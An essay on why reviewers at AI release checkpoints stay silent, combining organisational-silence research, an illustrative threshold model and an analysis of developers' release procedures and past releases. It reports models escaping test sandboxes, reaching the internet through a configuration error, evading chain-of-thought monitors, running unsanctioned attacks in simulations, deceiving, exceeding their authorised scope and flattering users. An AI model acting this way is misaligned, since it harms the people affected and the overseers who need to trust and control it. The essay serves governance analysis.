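# How AI release reviews can make objecting easier than staying silent

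## Why reviewers stay silent, and what objecting costs them

In a release review, an AI company examines a new model (the trained system behind a chatbot or a software agent) before offering it to the public. Company staff, and sometimes outside specialists, test whether the model could help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon, whether it follows its instructions, and whether its safeguards work. They report their findings to the people who decide on the release. A *release checkpoint* is a point in this process at which named people must review the model before the company may release it or widen its use. An *objection* is a reviewer's recorded statement that the company should stop, delay or change the release. *Silence* means having a concern at the checkpoint and not recording it.

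A reviewer who objects has to write the concern down, defend it, and perhaps hold up something that colleagues have spent a year on, while staying silent usually takes no work. Organisations in several fields have tried to make objecting easier. Some require every reviewer to approve or object by name, and some appoint a person to argue against the proposal. Others set a procedure for taking disputes to a higher authority, forbid retaliation (treating someone badly because they raised a concern), or give someone the power to halt the project. Most of the evidence on these procedures comes from medicine, nuclear regulation, spaceflight, manufacturing and expert committees, and little comes from AI companies. The research on why people stay silent comes largely from ordinary offices.

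### Eight reviewers and a launch date

Suppose a company has announced that its new model will launch on Thursday. On Monday eight reviewers, six employees and two outside experts, meet at the release checkpoint. One of the employees has spent two weeks testing how well the model can break into computers, and in three of her forty trial runs the model carried on after an instruction to stop. She does not know whether the fault lies in the model or in her test software, and finding out would take another week. The chair asks whether anyone has concerns. Nobody speaks, the minutes record no objections, and the model launches on Thursday.

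Suppose the model then does serious damage. It may be that nobody noticed the problem because there were too few tests or they covered the wrong things. Fixing that takes better testing, not rules about meetings. Someone may also have noticed and said nothing, as the tester did here. Or someone may have objected and the company released the model anyway, which is an *override*. An override is not always a mistake, since some objections are wrong and somebody has to decide. When it is a mistake, the cause is the judgement or incentives of the people in charge.

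The procedures listed above mainly address silence, though a power to halt a release is also relevant to overrides. Silence and failure to notice are hard to tell apart afterwards because the minutes look the same in both cases. Each also makes the other more likely. For example, another of the eight may have dismissed something odd in a different test that they would have taken seriously if they had heard about the three runs.

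### Fear, futility and unexamined rules

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) introduced the term "organizational silence" for employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. They treated it as a property of the organisation, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at individual employees' decisions. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of the same argument, they trace the pattern to managers who dislike bad news, especially from below, many of whom also believe, without saying so, that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers open few channels for criticism and react badly to the criticism they receive. Employees see this, discuss it with each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

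That theory is assembled from earlier studies, and each part would need testing, but one part matters a good deal for release reviews. Morrison and Milliken argue that the conclusions employees reach are often exaggerated. For example, someone voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. The two events may be unrelated, but employees tell each other that the company punishes dissenters. If this is right, a company that has never retaliated against anyone could still have reviewers who are afraid to object.

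The most detailed source on what employees themselves report is *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003). It draws on interviews of 25 to 45 minutes with 40 full-time employees, recruited from four part-time MBA classes at a large urban university, who worked in consulting, financial services, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of the 40 (85%) said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said outright that they were not.

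Some of the subjects they avoided are close to what a release review covers. Thirty-five percent had kept quiet about problems with the organisation's processes or performance, and 22.5% about disagreement with company policies or decisions. One man at a not-for-profit organisation said he and his colleagues usually didn't tell the people directing the projects about gaps in the research.

These figures count people rather than concerns, so somebody who kept quiet once in ten years adds as much to the 85% as somebody who does it weekly. The study therefore gives no *voice rate*, the share of privately held concerns that reviewers put on record before the decision. The sample was also small and fairly young, and its members volunteered for what the researchers had described as a study about speaking to superiors. Milliken and colleagues think that any wish to look good would have led people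 to under-report silence, since MBA students probably like to see themselves as outspoken. That seems plausible, but it does not show how closely the volunteers resemble other people.

Respondents could give more than one reason for staying silent. Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", came up in 30% of the interviews, and fear of damaging a relationship in 27.5%. Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, came up in 22.5%. Some respondents (20%) did not want to embarrass or harm somebody else, and nearly a third mentioned their own inexperience or junior position.

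According to Milliken and colleagues, labels matter because of what they lead to. A person known as a troublemaker loses credibility, and colleagues stop including them in discussions. Their work gets harder, because in most offices it depends on other people's goodwill, and eventually their career suffers. The researchers call this part speculative theory-building. If they are right, a guarantee against dismissal protects reviewers from only some of the consequences of objecting. The tester in the example might worry more about whether the launch team will answer her messages next month than about losing her job.

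MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* reports a consistently negative correlation between how courageous people judge a workplace behaviour to be and how often it happens. Fear of the consequences may deter people, but the causation may also run the other way, since rare acts tend to look brave.

Fear need not involve any weighing of consequences. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied what they called implicit voice theories: beliefs, which employees seldom examine, about the situations in which raising something at work is dangerous or out of place. Their work had four parts. Interviews in a large corporation suggested that such beliefs held people back even from suggestions meant to help the company. A survey then looked at whether the beliefs were more general, and two further studies developed questionnaire measures for five of them. The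 measures helped to predict silence over and above other known predictors. Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, describe the five, which in plain words are roughly these:

- Whoever built a process will take criticism of it as an offence.
- Nobody should speak up without solid data or a ready solution.
- Raising a problem in front of the boss's own superiors is disloyal.
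- The boss should hear about a problem in private before anyone mentions it in public.
- Pointing out problems harms a career.

The tester would break nearly all of these rules on Monday. She has three odd runs that she can't explain, she would be criticising her colleagues' work in front of senior people, and she has not warned her manager. The rule about solid data is a particular problem at a release checkpoint, because by the time somebody has fully worked out a concern, the launch may well have happened. Knoll and colleagues add that people can state such rules when asked and still not notice when they are following them.

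Their own study surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations in Portugal, in industries such as hospitality, finance and health. It measured implicit rules with a ten-question version of Detert and Edmondson's scale, and asked separately about silence from fear and silence from resignation ("because nothing will change, anyway") over the previous six weeks. With managers' openness and the organisation's climate held constant, people who scored one point higher on the seven-point scale of implicit rules scored 0.59 points higher on fearful silence and 0.42 points higher on resigned silence. About 23% of the variation in the rules was between teams, so colleagues partly share them. The data are self-reported and correlational, and people who have kept quiet may well adopt the rule afterwards to justify it.

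Shared beliefs also went with behaviour among engineers, perhaps the closest of these groups to technical reviewers. Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar studied 42 groups of engineers at a large chemical company and found that a group's shared beliefs about speaking up strongly predicted whether its members did so.

Futility is a separate reason for silence. A quarter of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed said that raising the issue would make no difference. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries, in which Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. Futility and fear call for different remedies, because protecting a reviewer from punishment does little if she expects the company to launch whatever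 she says. But in Knoll and colleagues' data, the correlation between fearful and resigned silence was 0.66 among individuals within teams, which makes it hard to tell which one is the problem in a given workplace.

### Does everyone else really agree?

A reviewer may also keep quiet because she takes the others' silence for agreement. If five of eight reviewers are uneasy and each sees seven calm faces, each may conclude that she alone is worried. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Morrison and Milliken describe top managers making a similar mistake when they read silence from employees as consensus and success.

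The interviews offer little support for the idea that people stay silent because they think none of their colleagues share their concern. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 told Milliken and colleagues that other employees knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. The researchers counted a yes only when the respondent gave some evidence, such as co-workers' private remarks. The same article cites the testimony of Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, who described a culture of intimidation at the firm and said that many people knew its finances were shaky.

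A mistaken belief that everyone agrees seems more likely at a release checkpoint than in an office where people have lunch together every day, because the eight reviewers ran different tests, two of them work elsewhere, and they have had little time to compare notes. This is an inference. It matters because collecting everyone's private view before the discussion would correct a mistaken belief, but would do much less for a group in which everybody already knows that others have doubts and nobody wants to go first.

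### A threshold for objecting

A simple formula shows how these causes fit together. It is an illustration only: the numbers are invented, the units are arbitrary, and the quantities would be very hard to measure in a real reviewer. Let

- q be the probability the reviewer gives to serious harm from the release,
- p the chance that her objection changes the decision,
- B the value she places on preventing the harm,
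- c the personal cost to her of objecting, and
- s the personal cost to her of staying silent, such as a bad conscience or later blame.

If she objects, she can expect to prevent harm worth q × p × B, and she pays c. If she keeps quiet she pays s. Objecting is therefore the better choice when

q × p × B + s > c,

and the probability of harm above which she speaks is

q* = (c − s) / (p × B).

With c = 5, s = 0, p = 0.2 and B = 50, q* is 5/10, or 0.5. She therefore stays silent unless she thinks serious harm is more likely than not, which is a strange standard for a dangerous product. If c falls to 2 and s rises to 1, q* falls to 0.1.

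Suppose the tester puts the probability of serious harm at 40%, three other reviewers put it at 30%, 20% and 15%, and the remaining four each put it at 2%. The table shows how many object under different conditions, with B fixed at 50.

| Conditions | c | s | p | q* | Reviewers who object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's meeting | 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Objections twice as likely to succeed | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2 |
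| Objecting cheaper, silence costly | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Objecting nearly futile | 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 2 | 0 |
| Silence as costly as objecting | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 8 |

When objecting is nearly futile, the threshold is 2, which no probability can reach. Even a reviewer certain of disaster would keep quiet, so the people in charge can learn nothing about the model from her silence.

The opposite extreme is just as uninformative. Once s reaches c, the threshold is zero and all eight reviewers object whatever they believe, including the four who think harm very unlikely. A decision-maker would then see the same eight objections for a safe model as for a dangerous one. Lowering q* brings out real concerns that would otherwise stay hidden, but also more *false alarms*, meaning objections to releases that were acceptable.

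p may also change, because decision-makers who hear many weak objections are likely to give less weight to the next one. With c = 2 and s = 1, a fall in p from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the threshold from 0.1 back to 0.4, and the tester at 40% is no longer above it. Reviewers may also count on one another to object. Each considers the chance that *her own* objection will make the difference, and that chance looks smaller if someone else seems likely to speak.

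The formula leaves out a good deal. Milliken and colleagues compared the choice their respondents described to this kind of expected-utility calculation, but warned that it misses emotion. Frightened people more readily recall things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the danger and set c too high. The formula fits Detert and Edmondson's unexamined rules even less well, because a reviewer who follows them may never weigh the consequences of speaking. A reviewer who wrongly believes she is the only one who disagrees may lower her own q, expect speaking to have less effect, and expect worse consequences for herself.

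Even so, the formula helps distinguish procedures that can look alike. A required sign-off, a reviewer's recorded approval under their own name, mainly raises s, because a reviewer with doubts can no longer say nothing. Appointing someone to argue against release lowers c for that person, since colleagues expect the criticism, but p may also fall if they treat it as a performance. An escalation path, a fixed route for taking unresolved objections to people with more authority, raises p. Protection from retaliation and anonymity both lower c, while the way leaders react to bad news affects what reviewers believe about both c and p. *Stop authority*, the power to halt a release without first persuading the people who want it, moves p close to 1. If c stays at 5 and s at 0, that would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. But stopping an announced launch alone probably has worse consequences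 for a person than raising a doubt in a meeting, and if c rises to 25, the threshold returns to 0.5.

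## How AI developers decide on a release, and what has happened to objections

The large AI developers have published documents describing how they examine a new model and who decides on its release. These procedures affect how likely an objection is to change the decision, because they determine how many people could stop a concern from going further. But the documents are the companies' own accounts of their rules, which a company can follow closely or loosely. The best check on these accounts comes from a handful of releases where employees, journalists or the company later described what people knew beforehand.

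### OpenAI's advisory group and chief executive

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* governs the release of the company's most capable models. It covers severe harm from a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, break into computer systems, or improve AI itself.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body that reviews evidence about risk and advises the leadership. The SAG judges whether the model has reached the High threshold, meaning it significantly increases existing dangers, or the Critical threshold, meaning it brings a new kind of danger. If the model has reached High, staff write a second report on the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards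 insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The same leadership appoints the SAG's members, for renewable one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The leadership can also act without the SAG, and OpenAI says explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster".

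A SAG member who says nothing therefore neither approves nor blocks a release. No rule requires each member to state a position, and a release could go ahead even if the whole group stayed silent. Disagreeing with the chair has little more effect than silence. OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decision and reasoning, but its decision rules don't provide for recording who disagreed.

Any employee may raise a concern about a possible violation of the framework, or about how the company is carrying it out. Suppose the tester from the earlier example reports her three odd runs, and the SAG's chair reads about them and decides they don't matter. The tester thinks the chair's judgement is wrong, but nobody has broken a rule, so a channel for reporting violations is an awkward place to say so.

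Each layer her concern must pass through lowers the chance that it changes the decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has a 70% chance of getting into the report in recognisable form, a 50% chance of then persuading the chair, and a 60% chance of then persuading the chief executive. The chance that it changes the decision is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21, about the same as the 0.2 assumed for Monday's meeting, although nobody along the way is especially hard to persuade. A separate route to a higher body would improve her chances, provided her concern could reach that body without passing through the same people.

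### The board committee above them

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI made the SSC an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams. Without that contact, the committee would hear only from the people whose decisions it is supposed to check.

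The April 2025 framework lets the SSC review decisions and demand reports, while the board can reverse a decision. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured stronger safeguards in October 2025, when they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Under the terms Delaware's attorney general announced, the SSC remains a committee of the non-profit that controls the business. It can require safety measures, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

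On paper that is full stop authority, but the committee can only halt a release over a problem it has heard about.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the first model the company rated Critical, because it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the rating and why OpenAI thought the safeguards were sufficient, and *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, summarises the launch. Neither mentions the SSC. In 2024, OpenAI reported that the committee had reviewed both the launch criteria for an earlier model, o1, and the results of its safety tests. The committee may have done the same for Astra, and may have asked hard questions, but an outsider can't tell from the two Astra documents.

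OpenAI does report bad news in the launch summary. Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the company's monitors read. When researchers told the model to evade monitoring during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but it does not say in the summary whether anyone at the company thought it was a reason to delay the launch.

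OpenAI also released Astra before publishing the rules it had meant to have ready for such a model. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have reached that level, and eleven days later it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It released Astra on 3 September. No rewritten framework appears to have been published by mid-November, so the division of powers described above may soon change.

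### Checkpoints that OpenAI added in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, adds a written justification. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI does not release the model until further measures reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. The SAG and outside experts contribute "as available and appropriate". A hesitant reviewer could use the list of conditions to record a doubt without opposing the release. The document refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for who makes the decision.

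Larger changes followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in some of the company's training and a new rule about alerts. When monitoring software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

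This rule applies to training and testing, not to release decisions, but it treats uncertainty in the opposite way from Monday's meeting. Under a rule like OpenAI's, work would have stopped until someone could explain the tester's three odd runs. Because software raises the alarm, no employee has to become known as the person who objected. The rule produces more false alarms, but one that interrupts a training job does much less harm than one that postpones an announced launch.

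In November, OpenAI described its checkpoints more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now passes through three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. It needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. For Astra, OpenAI had already introduced an evaluation of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as intended) that could block internal use.

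An earlier checkpoint should make objecting easier, because there may be no public launch date yet and fewer people are waiting. This is an inference, and OpenAI has published nothing on whether reviewers raise more concerns at the earlier stage. OpenAI also describes oversight loosely, saying its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, so some could go unexamined by either body.

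OpenAI has also begun to require *safety cases* in research. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent, taking actions by itself, must link to an approved safety case. The article is about Control Room, OpenAI's system for shutting such jobs down. OpenAI's description, as Raj gives it, does not identify who approves the cases.

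The requirement applies to research jobs rather than releases, but it shows how a safety case changes the effect of silence. A test that nobody ran does not stop a project that goes ahead unless someone objects. But if someone must first argue in writing that the project is safe, the missing test leaves a gap in the argument, and the approver must decide whether the gap matters. A safety case helps less when only one person has a concern. The people who write it usually want the project to proceed, and a colleague who has noticed something odd can still keep quiet.

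OpenAI has shown that it will stop work. In September 2026 a monitoring model detected that a model in training had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company halted training of its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Both this halt and the summer's pause followed an incident, so neither shows what happens when an employee has a doubt before anything has gone wrong.

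### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) organises the company's decisions around Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models as a group. The procedure has four steps.

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company asks for internal feedback, particularly on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders too.
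3. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release as a result.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a trust separate from Anthropic's management.

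Anthropic's process has one clear advantage for critics over OpenAI's framework. Their comments accompany the report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive both even if the chief executive disagrees. This happens only after the decision, though, and Anthropic does not specify whether the comments are passed on in full or in summary. Its rules on procedure and governance also do not cover what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree.

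Anthropic may defend going ahead partly on the ground that its models add relatively little to the dangers other companies' models already pose, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. The board and the LTBT have to approve a Risk Report only when this argument plays a major role in the decision. Both must then approve explicitly, so silence from either would stop the company. In all other cases, their silence leaves the decision standing. This extra check seems sensible, since a company under competitive pressure will find it easy to believe that the danger exists with or without its own models. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role.

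Timing is a bigger limitation. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. For a public release between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The RSO also approves relevant releases based on the company's risk assessments, but the four steps, including the request for feedback, apply to the Risk Reports. If a reviewer has doubts about a model that Anthropic releases two months after a report, the next report is not due for another one to four months, and the public will have the model throughout that time. Anthropic may well collect objections to individual releases in some other way, but the policy does not commit it to doing so.

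At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance see a version with very few. Many people could therefore notice a mistake, but each may count on somebody else to report it. As at OpenAI, staff can report breaches of the policy through a separate channel, which has the same drawback for someone who merely thinks a judgement is wrong.

In August 2026, OpenAI was pausing some of its work, while Anthropic argued that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The difference is hard to interpret from outside, because Anthropic may have had better safeguards or a higher tolerance for risk. Comments from Anthropic's staff might help settle the question, but the company does not commit to publishing them.

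### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other four developers described their procedures in documents from 2025, so some details may have changed.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without adequate safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and the company releases the model only once the appropriate governance body has found the case adequate. An earlier version named several internal councils that could give this approval. Because approval must be explicit, a council that said nothing would block the release. This is a stronger default than OpenAI's, although Google DeepMind does not explain what a council member in the minority can do. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the testing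 that precedes these decisions. Google combines automated assessments with red-teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to get round a model's safeguards, and much of the testing across the industry is still done inside the companies.

Under Microsoft's framework, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision after receiving test results and a recommendation. Under Meta's, senior managers decide after advice from researchers inside and outside the company. xAI planned to assign an owner to each risk, but did not identify a body that approves releases.

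| Developer | Who reviews | Who decides | Who else can delay or reverse | Where a dissenting view goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or designee | SSC and board | To the SAG's chair, with no separate record |
| Anthropic | Internal specialists and staff giving feedback | Chief executive and RSO | Board and LTBT, where they must approve | With the Risk Report to the board and LTBT, after the decision |
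| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model and write the safety case | Internal governance body | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Internal experts | Executives or delegates | Not specified | General channel for reporting concerns |
| Meta | Internal and outside experts | Senior managers | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI | Owners of individual risks | Not specified | Not specified | Government agencies, for imminent threats to the public |

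In these documents, none of the six treats a reviewer's silence as formal consent, and none requires every reviewer to record a yes or a no. In practice, silence works much like consent, because once the people in the third column approve, a release can proceed without anyone knowing what the silent reviewers thought.

It is also not entirely clear who can pause a model. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit, examined a composite developer based on the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). One named role could approve a model for temporary use before an audit had finished, but nobody was assigned to withdraw it. The companies may well have assigned these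 jobs privately, but that doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know who holds them.

Governments have so far done little to help a reviewer who objects. The US administration runs a voluntary review that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before its launch, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that Astra went through it, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The White House has not published the review's rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press and other news organisations described commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but mentioned no commitment to record reviewers' objections or pass them to the auditor. Chief executives have separately agreed to host outside assessors inside their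 companies, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, but how those assessors should escalate a concern is still undecided.

### Five releases and what people said beforehand

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies' joint safety board was supposed to approve such tests but had not approved this one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first disputed his account, then confirmed that the test had gone ahead without the safety board's review. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

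The checkpoint never happened, so this was neither silence at a checkpoint nor an override. Someone did speak up, but informally and afterwards. According to Kokotajlo, the joint board then did nothing to stop the wider launch. The obvious remedy is a technical or contractual barrier that prevents a test from starting without approval. Encouraging the board's members to speak more freely would have made no difference, because they didn't know about the test.

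The clearest case of an override is Google's launch of its chatbot Bard in March 2023. That April, the New York Times reported that two of Google's AI product reviewers had recommended against the launch because they believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, the director responsible for such reviews, altered their document, removing the recommendation and playing down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks for consideration. Google went ahead with the launch and described Bard as an experiment.

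The reviewers had put their objection in writing before the decision, so silence wasn't the problem. If the newspaper's sources are right, the senior managers who made the decision may never have read the objection as the reviewers wrote it. In that case, the concern was lost at the first layer in the earlier calculation. It is less certain whether the override was a mistake. Bard made embarrassing errors in public, but a decision-maker could reasonably have thought that a limited launch with warnings was an acceptable way to find them.

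The evidence on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is less clear. Two months later, employees told the Washington Post that the safety team had been pressed to finish its tests in about a week, and that the company had planned a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. According to techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety, but another representative, whom the newspaper did not name, acknowledged that the company had compressed the review.

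The public record doesn't show whether any employee asked for a delay in May. If some did, this was an override. If they complained only in July, to a reporter, it was silence at the checkpoint, and this case comes closer to that than the other four. The short schedule could have done damage either way, because people with a week to test will notice fewer problems and have weaker evidence for the ones they do notice.

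On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered its users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that automated evaluations and trials with a small group of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over the testers' impressions, and afterwards called this the wrong decision.

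The testers spoke up before the release, and the people in charge heard them but went ahead. This was a mild override, since OpenAI does not report that any tester asked it to cancel the launch. The testers had ignored the rule about solid data that Detert and Edmondson identified, and they were overruled in favor of people who had data. If nothing else had changed, a sensible tester might have concluded that mentioning such an impression again was pointless.

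OpenAI changed its rules. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking one. It also promised to block a launch based on testers' impressions alone, even when the measurements looked good. If the company keeps to this, a vague but well-founded doubt will have a better chance of stopping a launch than the testers' doubts had in April. The change should also lead to more false alarms, because plenty of models will feel slightly off to somebody.

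In the most recent case, by contrast, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its authorisation and for how it told users about the work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain also described a trade-off in which a model that is careful about its limits may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle, and said GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to this than earlier models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors.

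The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its annual developer conference and while some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, so it is real evidence that the company will give up a release for safety reasons. It is much weaker evidence about what happens to objections, because nobody has said publicly who first raised the concern or whether anyone had to argue for it. From what is public, poor test scores may have been enough. A better test of the new rules would be a case like the one in April 2025, when the measurements were good but the testers were uneasy.

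It is also hard to see why this model failed when GPT-6 Astra had passed. OpenAI's own tests before the September launch had found GPT-6 Astra far more likely than its predecessor to stay within its authorised scope. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision about GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so the two sets of results may not conflict. OpenAI has published nothing that would show whether any of its reviewers had similar doubts before 3 September.

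Jackson thinks that OpenAI probably made the right decision on GPT-6.1, but that no private company should make such decisions, because each has strong financial reasons to release and a cautious one may lose ground to its rivals. This argument concerns companies overriding their reviewers. A government regulator could prevent that, but it would still depend on somebody inside the company to mention what the tests had missed.

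### How far the known cases can be trusted

In two of the five cases, Bard and the sycophantic update, people objected and were overruled. The test in India bypassed its reviewers, and people may have stayed silent about GPT-4o. GPT-6.1 Astra was withheld, but it is not known where that decision originated. We can't conclude from these cases that overrides are common at AI companies and silence is rare.

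An overruled reviewer has a grievance, often a document, and a story that interests journalists. When an objection succeeds, the company fixes the model or quietly delays it, and few outsiders hear about it. A reviewer who kept a concern to herself leaves no record of it and may not want to mention it later.

Some invented numbers show how much this could distort the picture. Suppose reviewers had serious concerns about 100 releases. In 50 cases they stayed silent, in 30 they objected and the company listened, and in 20 they objected and the company overruled them. If the public learned of 2% of the silent cases, 10% of the successful objections and half of the overrides, it would know of 1 silent case, 3 successful objections and 10 overrides. Overrides would make up 71% of the known cases but only 20% of all cases.

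By August 2026 several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems, according to Axios. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. People leave jobs for many reasons, and without knowing what these people said at the checkpoints they attended, nobody can treat their departures as evidence of failed objections or of concerns they never raised.

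## Requiring every reviewer to state a position

At Monday's meeting, the chair asked whether anyone had concerns and took silence to mean that no one did. A company could replace that question with a better rule without hiring anyone or running another test. It would have to decide what happens when a reviewer does nothing, and how much evidence a reviewer must give to support a doubt.

### Four rules for the same meeting

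Under a *silence procedure*, a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. NATO, which acts by agreement among all its member governments, uses one for texts that don't need a debate. Officials circulate a draft, and a government that disagrees "breaks silence" in writing. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a similar rule in March 2020, with a deadline of at least 72 hours, because the pandemic kept delegates from meeting.

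Diplomats have staff to read the drafts, instructions from their governments, and a job that consists partly of objecting, but the tester has none of these. Suppose the chair emails the eight reviewers on Monday that the launch will go ahead unless somebody objects by noon on Wednesday. In one way this is better for her than the meeting, since she has two days to think and can write instead of speaking up in front of everyone. But the company now treats her silence as consent, along with that of a colleague who never opened the email. If she does object, she is the one person holding up a launch that would otherwise have gone ahead.

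On Monday the chair asked whether anyone objected. A reviewer who stays silent after that question commits to nothing, so nobody can easily hold her silence against her later. To object, she has to speak up within a few seconds, in front of the people whose work she is criticising.

If the company requires a named sign-off from each of the eight reviewers, a missing signature delays the release, so somebody will soon ask the tester for hers. She can sign despite her doubts, but her name will be on the record if the model does damage. In the earlier threshold formula, raising the penalty for silence from 0 to 3 lowers the threshold from 50% to 20%, which is low enough for the tester and the colleague at 30% to object. But the rule also exposes her, because once the other seven have signed, everyone can see whose name is missing. If that raises the penalty for objecting from 5 to 8, the threshold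 goes back to 50% and nobody objects.

Sign-offs also have practical drawbacks. Each reviewer gains something close to a veto, and a reviewer who falls ill holds up the launch. Companies usually solve this by letting a deputy sign, but the deputy may know much less about the tests.

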